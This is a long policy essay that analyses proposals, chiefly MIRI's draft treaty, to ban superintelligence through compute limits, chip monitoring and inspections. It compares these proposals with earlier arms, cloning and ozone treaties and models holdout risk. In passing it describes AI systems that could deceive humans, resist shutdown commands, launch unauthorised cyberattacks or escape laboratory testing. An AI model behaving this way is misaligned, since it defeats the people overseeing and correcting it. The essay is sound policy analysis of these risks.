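The change matters because a prosecutor could have argued that the first definition already covered today's best models, which write software, translate and answer exam questions in dozens of subjects at least as well as most people do. The second definition is harder to meet, but a court would still need to know which domains count and whether to compare the AI with an average adult or an expert. It is also broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, an AI that substantially exceeds people at essentially everything. TechRadar points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities, each harmless enough alone, add up to something unacceptable.

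The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Testers can already look for these abilities, so this part of the bill is easier to apply than the ban on superintelligence. But it could also cover many more systems, depending on how the department interprets it. Any chatbot can lie if asked, so the rule would cover all chatbots unless "deceive" is defined narrowly.

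The sponsors rely partly on removing dangerous abilities from models, such as the ability to resist a shutdown command or carry out an unauthorised cyberattack. The new department would supervise the removal, and a company could then presumably keep the repaired model. If the model were a superintelligence, the department would instead supervise its destruction. It's not obvious how officials would destroy a system capable of overthrowing the government, so this provision is useful mainly for systems that only just meet the definition of superintelligence.

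A compute limit avoids most of these arguments, because two engineers with the same records should get about the same total. But FLOP measures the amount of computation, not the danger. A developer could use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that only predicts the weather. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses, if the agency's director considers them safe and two-thirds of its council agree. That helps, but officials must then judge what is dangerous, which the compute limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

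The limit can also miss dangerous systems. Since 2024, developers have improved results by running a finished model for longer on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their approach. They think the agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but they are less sure if governments adopted it later.

### Why Protocol IV's wording would be too weak

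The If Anyone Builds It draft cites the CCW, the parent treaty of Protocol IV on blinding lasers, among the precedents for its opening article. That protocol is an obvious model for banning a technology early, but its wording would not work for superintelligence.

Protocol IV leaves governments free to develop, make and store blinding lasers. That is tolerable because a stored laser injures nobody. In MIRI's view, a superintelligence could escape from the laboratory testing it, so a ban that began at deployment would come too late. Under the MIRI draft, governments may not "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence "by any means", and must stop companies in their territory from doing so.

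The protocol also covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. A similar ban based on purpose would not apply to any AI company, because none is designing a system to destroy humanity. MIRI's presumption about intent closes this gap and is stricter than anything in Protocol IV.

### What a fixed limit permits later

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year, even if everybody obeys it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a legal training run could achieve after three years what took 27 times as much computing when the limit began, and after five years what took 243 times as much.

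| Limit, in FLOP | Equivalent after three years | Equivalent after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (MIRI's line for monitoring) | 2.7 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^24 (MIRI's ban) | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 10^25 (EU extra duties) | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| 10^26 (separate US bill) | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^28 |

At this rate, a developer who complied with MIRI's proposed ban could match DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B in about a year and a half. In a little over four years, the developer could match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. By then, an unmonitored developer could match a model trained today at MIRI's proposed legal maximum.

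These figures are very sensitive to the rate. If the required computing halved each year, the multiple after five years would be 32 instead of 243, and if the computing fell to a quarter each year, the multiple would be 1,024. Progress also comes in jumps. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the average rate.

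One answer is to keep lowering the limit. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year, the limit would have to drop from 10^24 operations to about 4 × 10^22 after three years and 4 × 10^21 after five. The chip limit would also have to fall, from sixteen H100s to about six-tenths of one after three years. After five, it would be about a fifteenth of an H100, which is less computing power than a good gaming computer has now. Inspectors can visit data centres, but they can't visit every home, and Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it were possible.

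MIRI therefore wants to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way around it, because better methods could still make AI more capable if only computing were limited. The restrictions would cover work on more capable general AI and on anything that would make the agreement harder to check. They could later extend to other approaches to AI that might need far less computing. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would stay legal.

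The agency could also act quickly when methods improved. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, its director could change the limits on training, chips or research immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would expire after 30 days unless the agency's council approved it, and if the council couldn't reach consensus within 24 hours, it would decide by majority vote. In the CCW, by contrast, a single government can block a change. The separate US bill would also be slower, because the energy secretary could propose a new definition of advanced AI but both houses of Congress would have to approve it.

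### Finding the chips and watching them

MIRI's system of checks depends on the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make. It would work roughly like this:

1. Governments find the existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, power consumption and tips from employees.
2. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, they move every large cluster to a declared site. Inspectors should be able to reach each site within 12 hours from an international airport.
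3. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory so that nobody can divert them.
4. Inspectors at the declared sites check what the chips are doing.
5. Governments look for forbidden research by interviewing scientists, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence.
6. If they find a violation, they start with diplomacy and sanctions, and can go on to disrupt the project by other means.

Scher and colleagues insist on the first step even though newer chips will soon outnumber the old ones, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, not a certain share of the world total. They also don't trust voluntary declarations, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

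Monitoring the chips is harder than finding them, because inspectors would have to tell whether a chip is running a finished model, which is allowed, or training a new one. The two can look alike, since one common training method has the model produce many answers and then adjusts it according to how good they are. MIRI hopes for tamper-resistant devices on the chips that would report what the chips are doing. Until those exist, inspectors would need continuous access to the buildings that house the chips.

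Checks would also have to be quick. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed does about 5 × 10^19 operations a second, so it could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in under six hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take a little over three weeks. Annual inspections would be useless against this, and even monthly ones might come too late. Scher and colleagues admit that a government that expelled the inspectors could start training soon afterwards. If everyone had destroyed their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give others much longer to respond. MIRI chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using today's AI.

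The research rules are probably the weakest part of the system, because a better training method can fit in a notebook. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough for governments to keep track of. Inspectors could also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar one would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. But a careful violator could evade this check by keeping the new method away from monitored sites until it was time for a forbidden run.

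A government that keeps track of scientists could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence might gain more power than any government has now. They suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight as safeguards, though a government that wanted to abuse the powers might ignore both.

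### Comparison with earlier arms agreements

The landmine and laser treaties offer little guidance on how to verify a ban. Protocol IV has no inspections. The Ottawa Convention relies mainly on annual reports from its members, though they can vote to send a fact-finding mission. MIRI draws its checks more from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

| Agreement | What it limits | Checks |
|---|---|---|
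| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | The spread of nuclear weapons | International inspectors visit declared nuclear sites |
| START (1991) | 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side | Satellites, exchanges of data and visits by the other side |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | All chemical weapons | International inspectors visit factories and monitor the destruction of stocks |
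| MIRI's draft | Training runs, chips and AI research | International inspectors with access to chip sites, plus national intelligence |

MIRI's annotations also mention the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the battleships each country had to scrap. AI chips are easier to hide than battleships, since a single chip fits in a suitcase. But the thousands needed for a large training run use so much electricity and give off so much heat that a satellite may be able to spot the building.

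Inspections limited to declared sites can miss secret programmes. Nuclear inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities in the 1980s but did not discover its secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on broader inspection powers. MIRI has tried to learn from such cases by including challenge inspections in its proposal. A majority of the agency's council could order these inspections at undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention is tougher on paper, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own council vote to stop it.

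The closest comparison for the research rules is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which also covers work that a few scientists can do in an ordinary-looking laboratory. The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Other countries learned how large the programme was only from defectors. This supports MIRI's emphasis on whistleblowers, but it also suggests that they may come forward many years too late.

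An AI treaty would also have to work better than these treaties did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally considered a success, although India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it and North Korea left and built its own. The world has lived with those failures, but in MIRI's view, a single superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so one undetected project could defeat the purpose of the ban. Someone who thinks the risk is smaller could accept a system that catches most violations and delays the rest.

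## Do the landmine, laser and cloning bans carry over to superintelligence?

People who want to ban superintelligence mention landmines, blinding lasers and cloning, but they seldom base much of their argument on them. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, mentions the Ottawa Convention on landmines once in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, an opinion piece for Transformer. He lists it among the treaties Britain helped to negotiate, to suggest that Britain could lead the way to another. This is generous to Britain, because Canada, Austria and Norway led the landmine talks and Britain had at first preferred a different forum. Hunt's evidence that rival powers can agree at all comes from nuclear and chemical weapons instead.

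Hunt also opened a House of Lords debate on a moratorium in January 2026. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he praised the committee on fertility treatment that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired in the 1980s. The committee proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in a laboratory when, he said, scientists could grow them for only two days. This is a closer parallel than landmines because the committee proposed the limit before anyone could reach it, which also made it easy to accept. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days, and some scientists have since asked for a longer limit.

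In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, lists four technologies that humanity chose not to develop or chose to stop advancing: human cloning, germ-line engineering (changing genes that children will inherit), eugenics and advanced biological weapons. Human cloning is the only one that nobody is known to have carried out. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, many governments sterilised people under eugenic laws, and the Soviet Union built biological weapons after promising not to. Aguirre's wording covers these cases, because people later stopped or slowed all three. But stopping after the first few cases would not work for superintelligence, which he thinks humans would almost certainly be unable to control.

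In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on the draft treaty, MIRI's Aaron Scher lists the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties and the agreement to protect the ozone layer as historical analogies, but not the landmine, laser or cloning bans. He wants his audience to conclude that people have done similar things before, not that the proposal is normal or easy. In the written version, Scher and colleagues do cite the blinding laser protocol, but they warn that precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective".

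### Possible or effective?

A single ban that held is enough to refute the claim that nobody can ever stop a technology. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point with everyday examples. The United States restricts new drugs, nuclear power and house building, and every state makes hair stylists pass an exam. Yudkowsky and Soares think much of this regulation goes too far, and they take that as proof that governments can slow things down.

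Examples alone can't show that a particular ban would work, because people can pick them to support either side. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often governments hold back, since weapons that nobody built are easy to forget. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. But in *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg lists restrictions that failed. American controls on encryption in the 1990s couldn't keep code from crossing borders, and recreational drugs remain widespread after decades of drug laws.

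It is more useful to ask whether superintelligence resembles the banned technologies in the ways that helped those bans than to estimate a success rate, because nobody has a complete list of attempted bans. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which counts landmines and blinding lasers among the successes of arms control, gives four conditions that favour an agreement: the line between banned and permitted weapons is clear, people's horror at the weapon outweighs its military value, countries can check each other's compliance, and only a few countries need to agree.

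### Four points of comparison

| Technology | Value given up | Effect of a few holdouts | What separates banned from permitted | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Moderate | Harm where they lay mines | Whether the victim sets it off | Over 50 countries had made them |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Harm to the soldiers they target | What the designer intended | A few countries |
| Reproductive cloning | Low | Harm to the children and mothers involved | Placing a cloned embryo in a womb | In principle, a well-equipped fertility clinic |
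| Superintelligence | Very high, if people could control it | Possibly harm to everyone | How capable the system is | A few makers of advanced chips |

AI's value is the most obvious obstacle to a similar ban on superintelligence. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and finds that chemical and biological weapons were easier to give up because they are unreliable and hard to control. Nuclear weapons are far more valuable, but only to armed forces. AI offers both military and economic advantages, and each adds to the incentive to pursue the other.

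Advocates reply that a ban would sacrifice much less than this suggests. Aguirre thinks people can get nearly all the benefits they want from weaker and more transparent systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody enjoys the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone. Even if both points are true, a ban might still be hard to agree on, because a government that expects to keep control of a superintelligence believes it has a great deal to lose. Pentagon officials, by contrast, could see that they had no use for blinding lasers.

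Superintelligence also doesn't horrify people the way landmines and blinding lasers did. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that the case for banning a weapon depends on how horrible people find it relative to its military value. Campaigners against landmines could point to amputees, and campaigners against blinding lasers could at least show what sudden blindness does to a person. No superintelligence has hurt anyone, and the most similar systems today help people write letters and computer programs.

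It would also be harder to tell a banned superintelligence from a permitted AI, because the two would differ mainly in degree. The three earlier bans separate things that differ in kind, even if the wording on lasers is vague. Scher compares developers to someone driving towards a cliff in fog, who knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) contrasts AI, which has many civilian uses, with landmines and missiles, and concludes that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible.

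Compared with the earlier bans, a ban on superintelligence would have its greatest advantage in controlling supply. Armed groups can make landmines in workshops, but advanced AI depends on chips that very few companies can produce. Nvidia designs many of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes their most important parts, and the Dutch company ASML builds machines that TSMC needs. Scher estimates that about three factories produce all the main processors, though he calls the number speculative. Inspectors could monitor three factories far more easily than they could check the world's fertility clinics for human cloning.

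This advantage may not last. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since 2022, which gives China a strong reason to build its own supply. The advantage would also matter less as training became more efficient.

### What two holdouts can do

If the armies that lay 80% of the world's new mines gave them up and the rest carried on as before, new harm would fall by roughly 80%, assuming each mine does about the same damage. The bans on blinding lasers and cloning are similar, since one violation doesn't undo the good done by everyone else's restraint.

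Suppose that ten companies or governments are trying to build a superintelligence, and that each has a 5% chance every year of producing a catastrophic one. The chance that all ten avoid it in a given year is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the yearly risk is about 40%. If eight of them comply with a ban, the yearly risk falls to about 10%, which looks almost as good as the result for landmines. But over ten years, the two holdouts have 20 chances to produce a catastrophic one, and the risk is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

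| Builders who carry on | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 99% |
| 2 | 10% | 64% |
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Cutting the number of builders by 80% therefore reduces the ten-year risk by only about a third, because a single builder can cause a catastrophe. The ban does delay the danger, since the risk passes 50% in the second year with ten builders but takes almost seven years to get there with two.

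The calculation assumes that the builders' chances are independent and stay the same from year to year. They probably aren't independent, since everyone would fail together if superintelligence required an idea nobody has had yet. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody can build it this decade, and that otherwise each builder has a 10% chance a year, which keeps the average at 5%. The ten-year risk from two holdouts falls to 44%, but the risk from all ten builders falls to 50%, so the restraint of the other eight reduces the risk by only six percentage points.

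The holdouts may also be weaker than the builders who comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Those holdouts would start behind, and they would fall further behind if they couldn't buy chips or copy the leaders' methods. If each of two holdouts had a 1% chance a year instead of 5%, the ten-year risk would be 18%. But a holdout might try harder if it had no competitors left, and if each had a 10% chance a year, the ten-year risk would be 88%.

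A ban would have to cut each holdout's chance to about 0.05% a year, a hundredth of the original figure, to bring the ten-year risk below 1%. Persuading most countries to sign wouldn't do that. MIRI's plan would also deny non-members the chips and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, shared the same worry in the Lords debate but reached the opposite conclusion. According to Hansard, he argued that North Korea obtained nuclear weapons even though they take enormous resources, and that superintelligence would be easier to build in secret. Because whoever builds it first may win everything, he would rather the West did so than North Korea or al-Qaeda.

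Markham's argument is strong against a moratorium that only Western countries keep, but Hunt asked for an international one. Markham also overstates how easily a small group could hide the work today. According to Scher, one leading AI chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town. A government might be able to run one unnoticed, but Al-Qaeda could not. Small groups will become a more realistic concern if training gets much cheaper.

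### Dean Ball's case against a ban

Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the Future of Life Institute's statement with its president, Max Tegmark, in late 2025. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, which has the transcript, Ball's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A ban needs a law, and the law needs a definition of superintelligence.
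2. Any workable definition will cover AI that people want. Ball expects that by about 2030 one system will have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences and become a better lawyer than any human, without threatening anybody.
3. In practice, lawmakers would pick a generation of models and forbid it, allowing GPT-6, say, and banning GPT-7.
4. To learn whether the forbidden model is safe, somebody has to build at least large parts of it, so governments would have to authorise a special group.
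5. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a global cartel of governments, which could be dangerous in itself.

He also doubts that enough countries would cooperate.

The fourth and fifth steps describe a problem that the earlier bans did not have. The Ottawa Convention lets members keep some mines for training deminers, which gives nobody power over anyone else. Laws against human cloning leave scientists free to study cloning in monkeys. But an exemption for research on superintelligence could give the exempted group what everyone else had renounced. MIRI's proposal only partly avoids this problem. It would forbid everyone to build superintelligence at first, but one of its suggested conditions for ending the halt is an AI project under global monitoring, which is close to the monopoly Ball fears.

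Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. Governments could treat AI like medicines or nuclear reactors and make each company show independent experts that its system was safe enough. A reactor's builder, he said, has to calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years. Ball observed that this was licensing, not a ban. The two might not differ much at first, because no company would get a licence if none could show that its superintelligence was controllable.

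Ball answered that a regulator with such broad powers would attract every industry that feared competition from AI, and might end up refusing models because they threatened jobs. Sandberg describes a precedent in Canada, which prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for it. The landmine and cloning bans had less of this trouble because hardly anyone stood to profit from banning either.

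### Will somebody build it anyway?

Another objection is that no ban can hold for ever. Sandberg sets out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which is that people will eventually obtain every important capability that a possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by rotating screws about four centuries before anyone flew a helicopter. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and others finished most of it in 1991.

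On this view, the bans on blinding lasers and human cloning are weak counterexamples. Sandberg attributes the success of the cloning restrictions simply to very low demand, and reports little interest in blinding lasers. If enough people wanted either, somebody would presumably supply it. Many people already want superintelligence, and several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it.

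The conjecture has no deadline, however, and a moratorium only has to last until people can build superintelligence safely. If a ban kept the worldwide chance of a breakout to 1% a year, the total risk would be about 26% after 30 years and 63% after a century. So even if the conjecture is right about the distant future, a ban could give researchers decades they would not otherwise have had. The conjecture also assumes that research continues, and MIRI wants to stop the relevant research. Sandberg himself sees the danger as a good reason for people to coordinate to prevent the conjecture from coming true, though he puts more hope in speeding up protective technologies.

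Sandberg's survey of past bans also suggests that a ban is more likely to work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, if few people want it, and if one body makes and enforces the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can make the technology cheaply in small, hidden workshops, especially if the incentives are strong and many parties are involved. Superintelligence currently requires large, visible equipment, but many people want it, and there would be a single decision-maker only if the United States and China created one.

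Every ban he reviewed had gaps. Gaps would be tolerable in a cloning ban, but the holdout calculation shows why they matter much more in a ban on superintelligence.

### Does shared danger make states comply?

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former British defence secretary Des Browne disagrees with the pessimists. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so every government should in principle be able to agree to ban it. Scher makes a related argument that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too, unlike nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over its enemies.

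Tegmark calls the contest to build superintelligence a "suicide race" and expects China to stop its own companies from building it, because the Communist Party wouldn't permit anything that could overthrow it. He cites Elon Musk's account of warning senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country. According to Tegmark, China introduced its first AI regulations within about a month. The story is secondhand, and China had already regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes by then, but it is hard to doubt that the Chinese government wants to stay in charge.

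How much this helps depends on how sure governments are that superintelligence would be disastrous. A government that was sure its own superintelligence would kill its people would have no reason to build it, whatever its rivals did. But suppose it puts the chance of disaster at 10% and believes a rival will go ahead regardless. It faces that 10% even if it holds back, and building superintelligence first might at least keep it from being at the rival's mercy. Both governments would be better off under a ban that bound them both, but each has a reason to cheat if it suspects the other will. Similarly, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined.

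Few governments are close to certain of the danger. Scher concedes that people do not yet generally see AI as dangerous in the way nuclear and chemical weapons are. In the debate between Tegmark and Ball, Tegmark put the probability that humans would lose control above 90% if AI went unregulated. Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01%, a number he later said he had made up on the spot. Baroness Lloyd, the British minister who replied to Hunt in the Lords, didn't take up the idea of a moratorium and said Britain would be safest if it led in AI.

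Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is the main obstacle, and they wrote their book to change people's minds. If they succeeded, the shared danger would be a better reason to keep a ban on superintelligence than any army had for giving up landmines. At present, it mostly persuades people who already support a ban.

### Nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties

Nuclear arms control is a better test than landmines of whether states can limit something they badly want. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that most of the ambitious efforts to check compliance with arms agreements have been nuclear. Outside the nuclear field, only two major arms agreements since the Second World War have required verification. One is the Chemical Weapons Convention. The other, which its members have abandoned, limited tanks, artillery and other conventional forces in Europe.

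The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered countries help with nuclear power in return for restraint. MIRI's proposal would similarly give members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and a superintelligence ban could not exempt anyone, least of all the countries closest to building it. Enforcement has also been difficult. Scher cites the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the American and Israeli air strikes of 2025, and says he doesn't know how effective the strikes were.

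The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent for inspection. Many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary industrial uses, so inspectors have long experience of checking factories without closing them down, much as they would need to do with data centres. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has pointed to the rules on chemical weapons as a template, according to a speech by Baroness Foster in the Lords debate. The convention has survived violations, including Syria's use of chemical weapons after it joined. The 1972 ban on biological weapons shows the risk of doing without inspectors, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws parallels between its verification problems and those of AI.

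The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, the chemicals in fridges and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty became universal only in 2009, and Lord Clement-Jones was wrong to tell the Lords that every country had signed it within two years. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. MIRI's plan to keep AI chips from non-members would work in a similar way.

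Countries gave up much less under the ozone treaty, though, than they would by banning superintelligence. Scher compares the CFC market, worth around $10 billion at the time, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The first figure is a market's sales and the second is a company's value, so it is fairer to compare sales. Nvidia's were about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, still 13 times as much. Manufacturers also found other chemicals to use in fridges, whereas superintelligence has no obvious substitute.

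The ban on CFCs could also withstand a temporary violation. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell, and the damage to the ozone layer was small. A violation that lasted as long might defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence. The three treaties are better models than the Ottawa Convention for bargaining, inspections and pressure on non-members, but all of them could work despite some cheating.

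### Bans under military threat

Five European countries left the Ottawa Convention in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never joined. More than 160 others stayed, most of them under much less threat. A ban is hardest to keep for countries next to a rival that has not accepted it. To avoid this, MIRI proposes making the United States and China the founding members of a superintelligence ban, each with a veto over important decisions.

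Some of the five countries that left the landmine ban did so even though their own commanders had recently said they could manage without mines. It would be much harder to stop a frightened government from pursuing a technology that its advisers considered decisive.

The problem remains even if every country joins the treaty. The nuclear agreement of the 1980s that Hunt cites is probably the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range missiles. It had thorough inspections, but the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. Suspicion alone might lead a country to leave a superintelligence treaty. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk that someone is running a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

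Other countries would also have less time to respond if a country broke a ban on superintelligence. Finland plans to start making mines about two years after leaving the landmine treaty, but a country with a large data centre could break MIRI's training limit within a day.

One difference from landmines favours an AI ban. Poland expects its mines to help defend it. If it thought they were likely to destroy the country, Russian threats would not make it want them. A government that thought superintelligence was likely to destroy its country would try to stop a rival from building it instead of racing to build its own. That would preserve the ban, but it might lead to air strikes on data centres, which Scher lists as a last resort and which a nuclear-armed country might treat as an act of war.

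## Should effort move from alignment research to prohibition?

People who fear superintelligence can work on making it safe or on stopping anyone from building it. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty on training limits, spent years on alignment theory, but since 2024 it has put policy and public communication ahead of that research. Whether other researchers and donors should do the same depends partly on how much a ban would rely on alignment research.

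### The case for switching

The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt thinks alignment research is worse than useless. In a Scientific American essay from the winter of 2023–24, he claims that nobody will ever find more than partial solutions, which a superintelligence would get around. In his view, these partial solutions still encourage people to believe that somebody will have the answer in time, so he describes safety standards and government orders as "enabling irresponsible development of ever-more-powerful AI". He wants a worldwide pause on the largest new models while people debate what to do.

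Some of the history supports him. Reinforcement learning from human feedback grew partly out of safety research. In this training method, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. It made models less likely to produce abuse and also turned them into assistants that people would pay for. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to concentrate on safety, and it now builds some of the world's most capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a leading company pulls its competitors towards better safety practices but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

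However, companies probably wouldn't stop building AI if the safety researchers left. They would more likely carry on with worse-behaved models and fewer ways of noticing the bad behavior. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, which someone had to develop. Even this example is mixed, because research that makes a model safer can also make it easier to sell. According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

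Tamlyn Hunt's proposal for a pause doesn't quite follow from his premise either, since a problem with no possible solution calls for a permanent ban.

### What alignment researchers would do during a ban

The halt MIRI proposes would last until researchers solved alignment. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes one of MIRI's suggested conditions for ending it, an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). If most alignment researchers left to campaign for a halt and succeeded, few people would remain to do the work that could end it.

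Some opponents of a pause argue that alignment researchers wouldn't make much progress during one. Engineers usually get a complex system right by building it, watching it fail and correcting it, and a pause would leave researchers with only old models to test. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study and worked largely on theory. MIRI did a lot of that work and has since said that much of it failed. These opponents think a long pause would bring those conditions back.

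The objection was stronger in 2023, when campaigners first asked for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees that a pause made little sense then, because models couldn't yet carry out long tasks, or deceive and cheat in any significant way. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

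A halt on MIRI's terms would leave researchers with these models and allow a lot of retraining, since the proposed limit on further training of a finished model is 10^23 FLOP. Each attempt in Anthropic's experiment with copies of Claude took about 30 minutes on one chip. If the chip was an H100 running at half speed, that is roughly 10^18 FLOP, or a hundred-thousandth of the limit. The agreement's separate restrictions on AI research might be a bigger obstacle, depending on how officials distinguished alignment work from work that makes models more capable.

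But some failures may appear only in models more capable than today's. Researchers could prepare for those during a halt, though they would still have to find out afterwards whether their methods worked.

Ending a halt could also be dangerous. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, a dollar will buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers who had waited that long could suddenly train far larger models, and researchers would have less time to correct mistakes between generations. Finke envisages raising the training limit gradually, which would help if governments kept to the schedule.

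### A simple model of the choice

The model below is an original illustration, and its numbers are invented. It has three quantities:

- *b* is the chance that a ban holds until people are ready to end it;
- *a* is the chance that alignment succeeds without a ban;
- *c* is the chance that alignment succeeds after a ban.

Without a successful ban, the chance of disaster is 1 − *a*. With one, it is 1 − *c*. The total risk is therefore

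(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *c*).

Suppose *a* is 0.2, *c* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3. The risk is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.68. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

| Change | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| The ban is more likely to hold (*b* = 0.4) | 64% |
| Alignment without a ban is more likely to succeed (*a* = 0.3) | 61% |
| Alignment after a ban is more likely to succeed (*c* = 0.7) | 65% |
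| The ban is permanent and, if it takes hold, never fails | 56% |

Each percentage point added to *b* reduces the risk by *c* − *a*, which here is 0.4 of a point. If *c* equals *a*, the ban only postpones the danger. If *c* is lower than *a*, perhaps because research stagnated and the halt ended suddenly, a ban that holds increases the risk.

Suppose that researchers move into campaigning and raise *b* from 0.3 to 0.4. The risk falls by four points if *a* and *c* stay the same. If the researchers' departure lowers both *a* and *c* by more than four points, the move increases the risk. The answer therefore depends on who moves. A lawyer or publicist who has never worked on alignment can raise *b* without lowering *a* or *c*, but a leading alignment researcher probably can't.

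In the model, whether alignment research and a ban help each other depends on the kind of research. Adding a point to *a* reduces the risk by 1 − *b* points, so methods that developers could use in a hurry are worth less as a ban becomes more likely. Adding a point to *c* reduces the risk by *b* points, so slow, fundamental research becomes worth more. Someone who expects a ban to succeed therefore has a reason to change the kind of alignment research they do, but not necessarily to leave the field.

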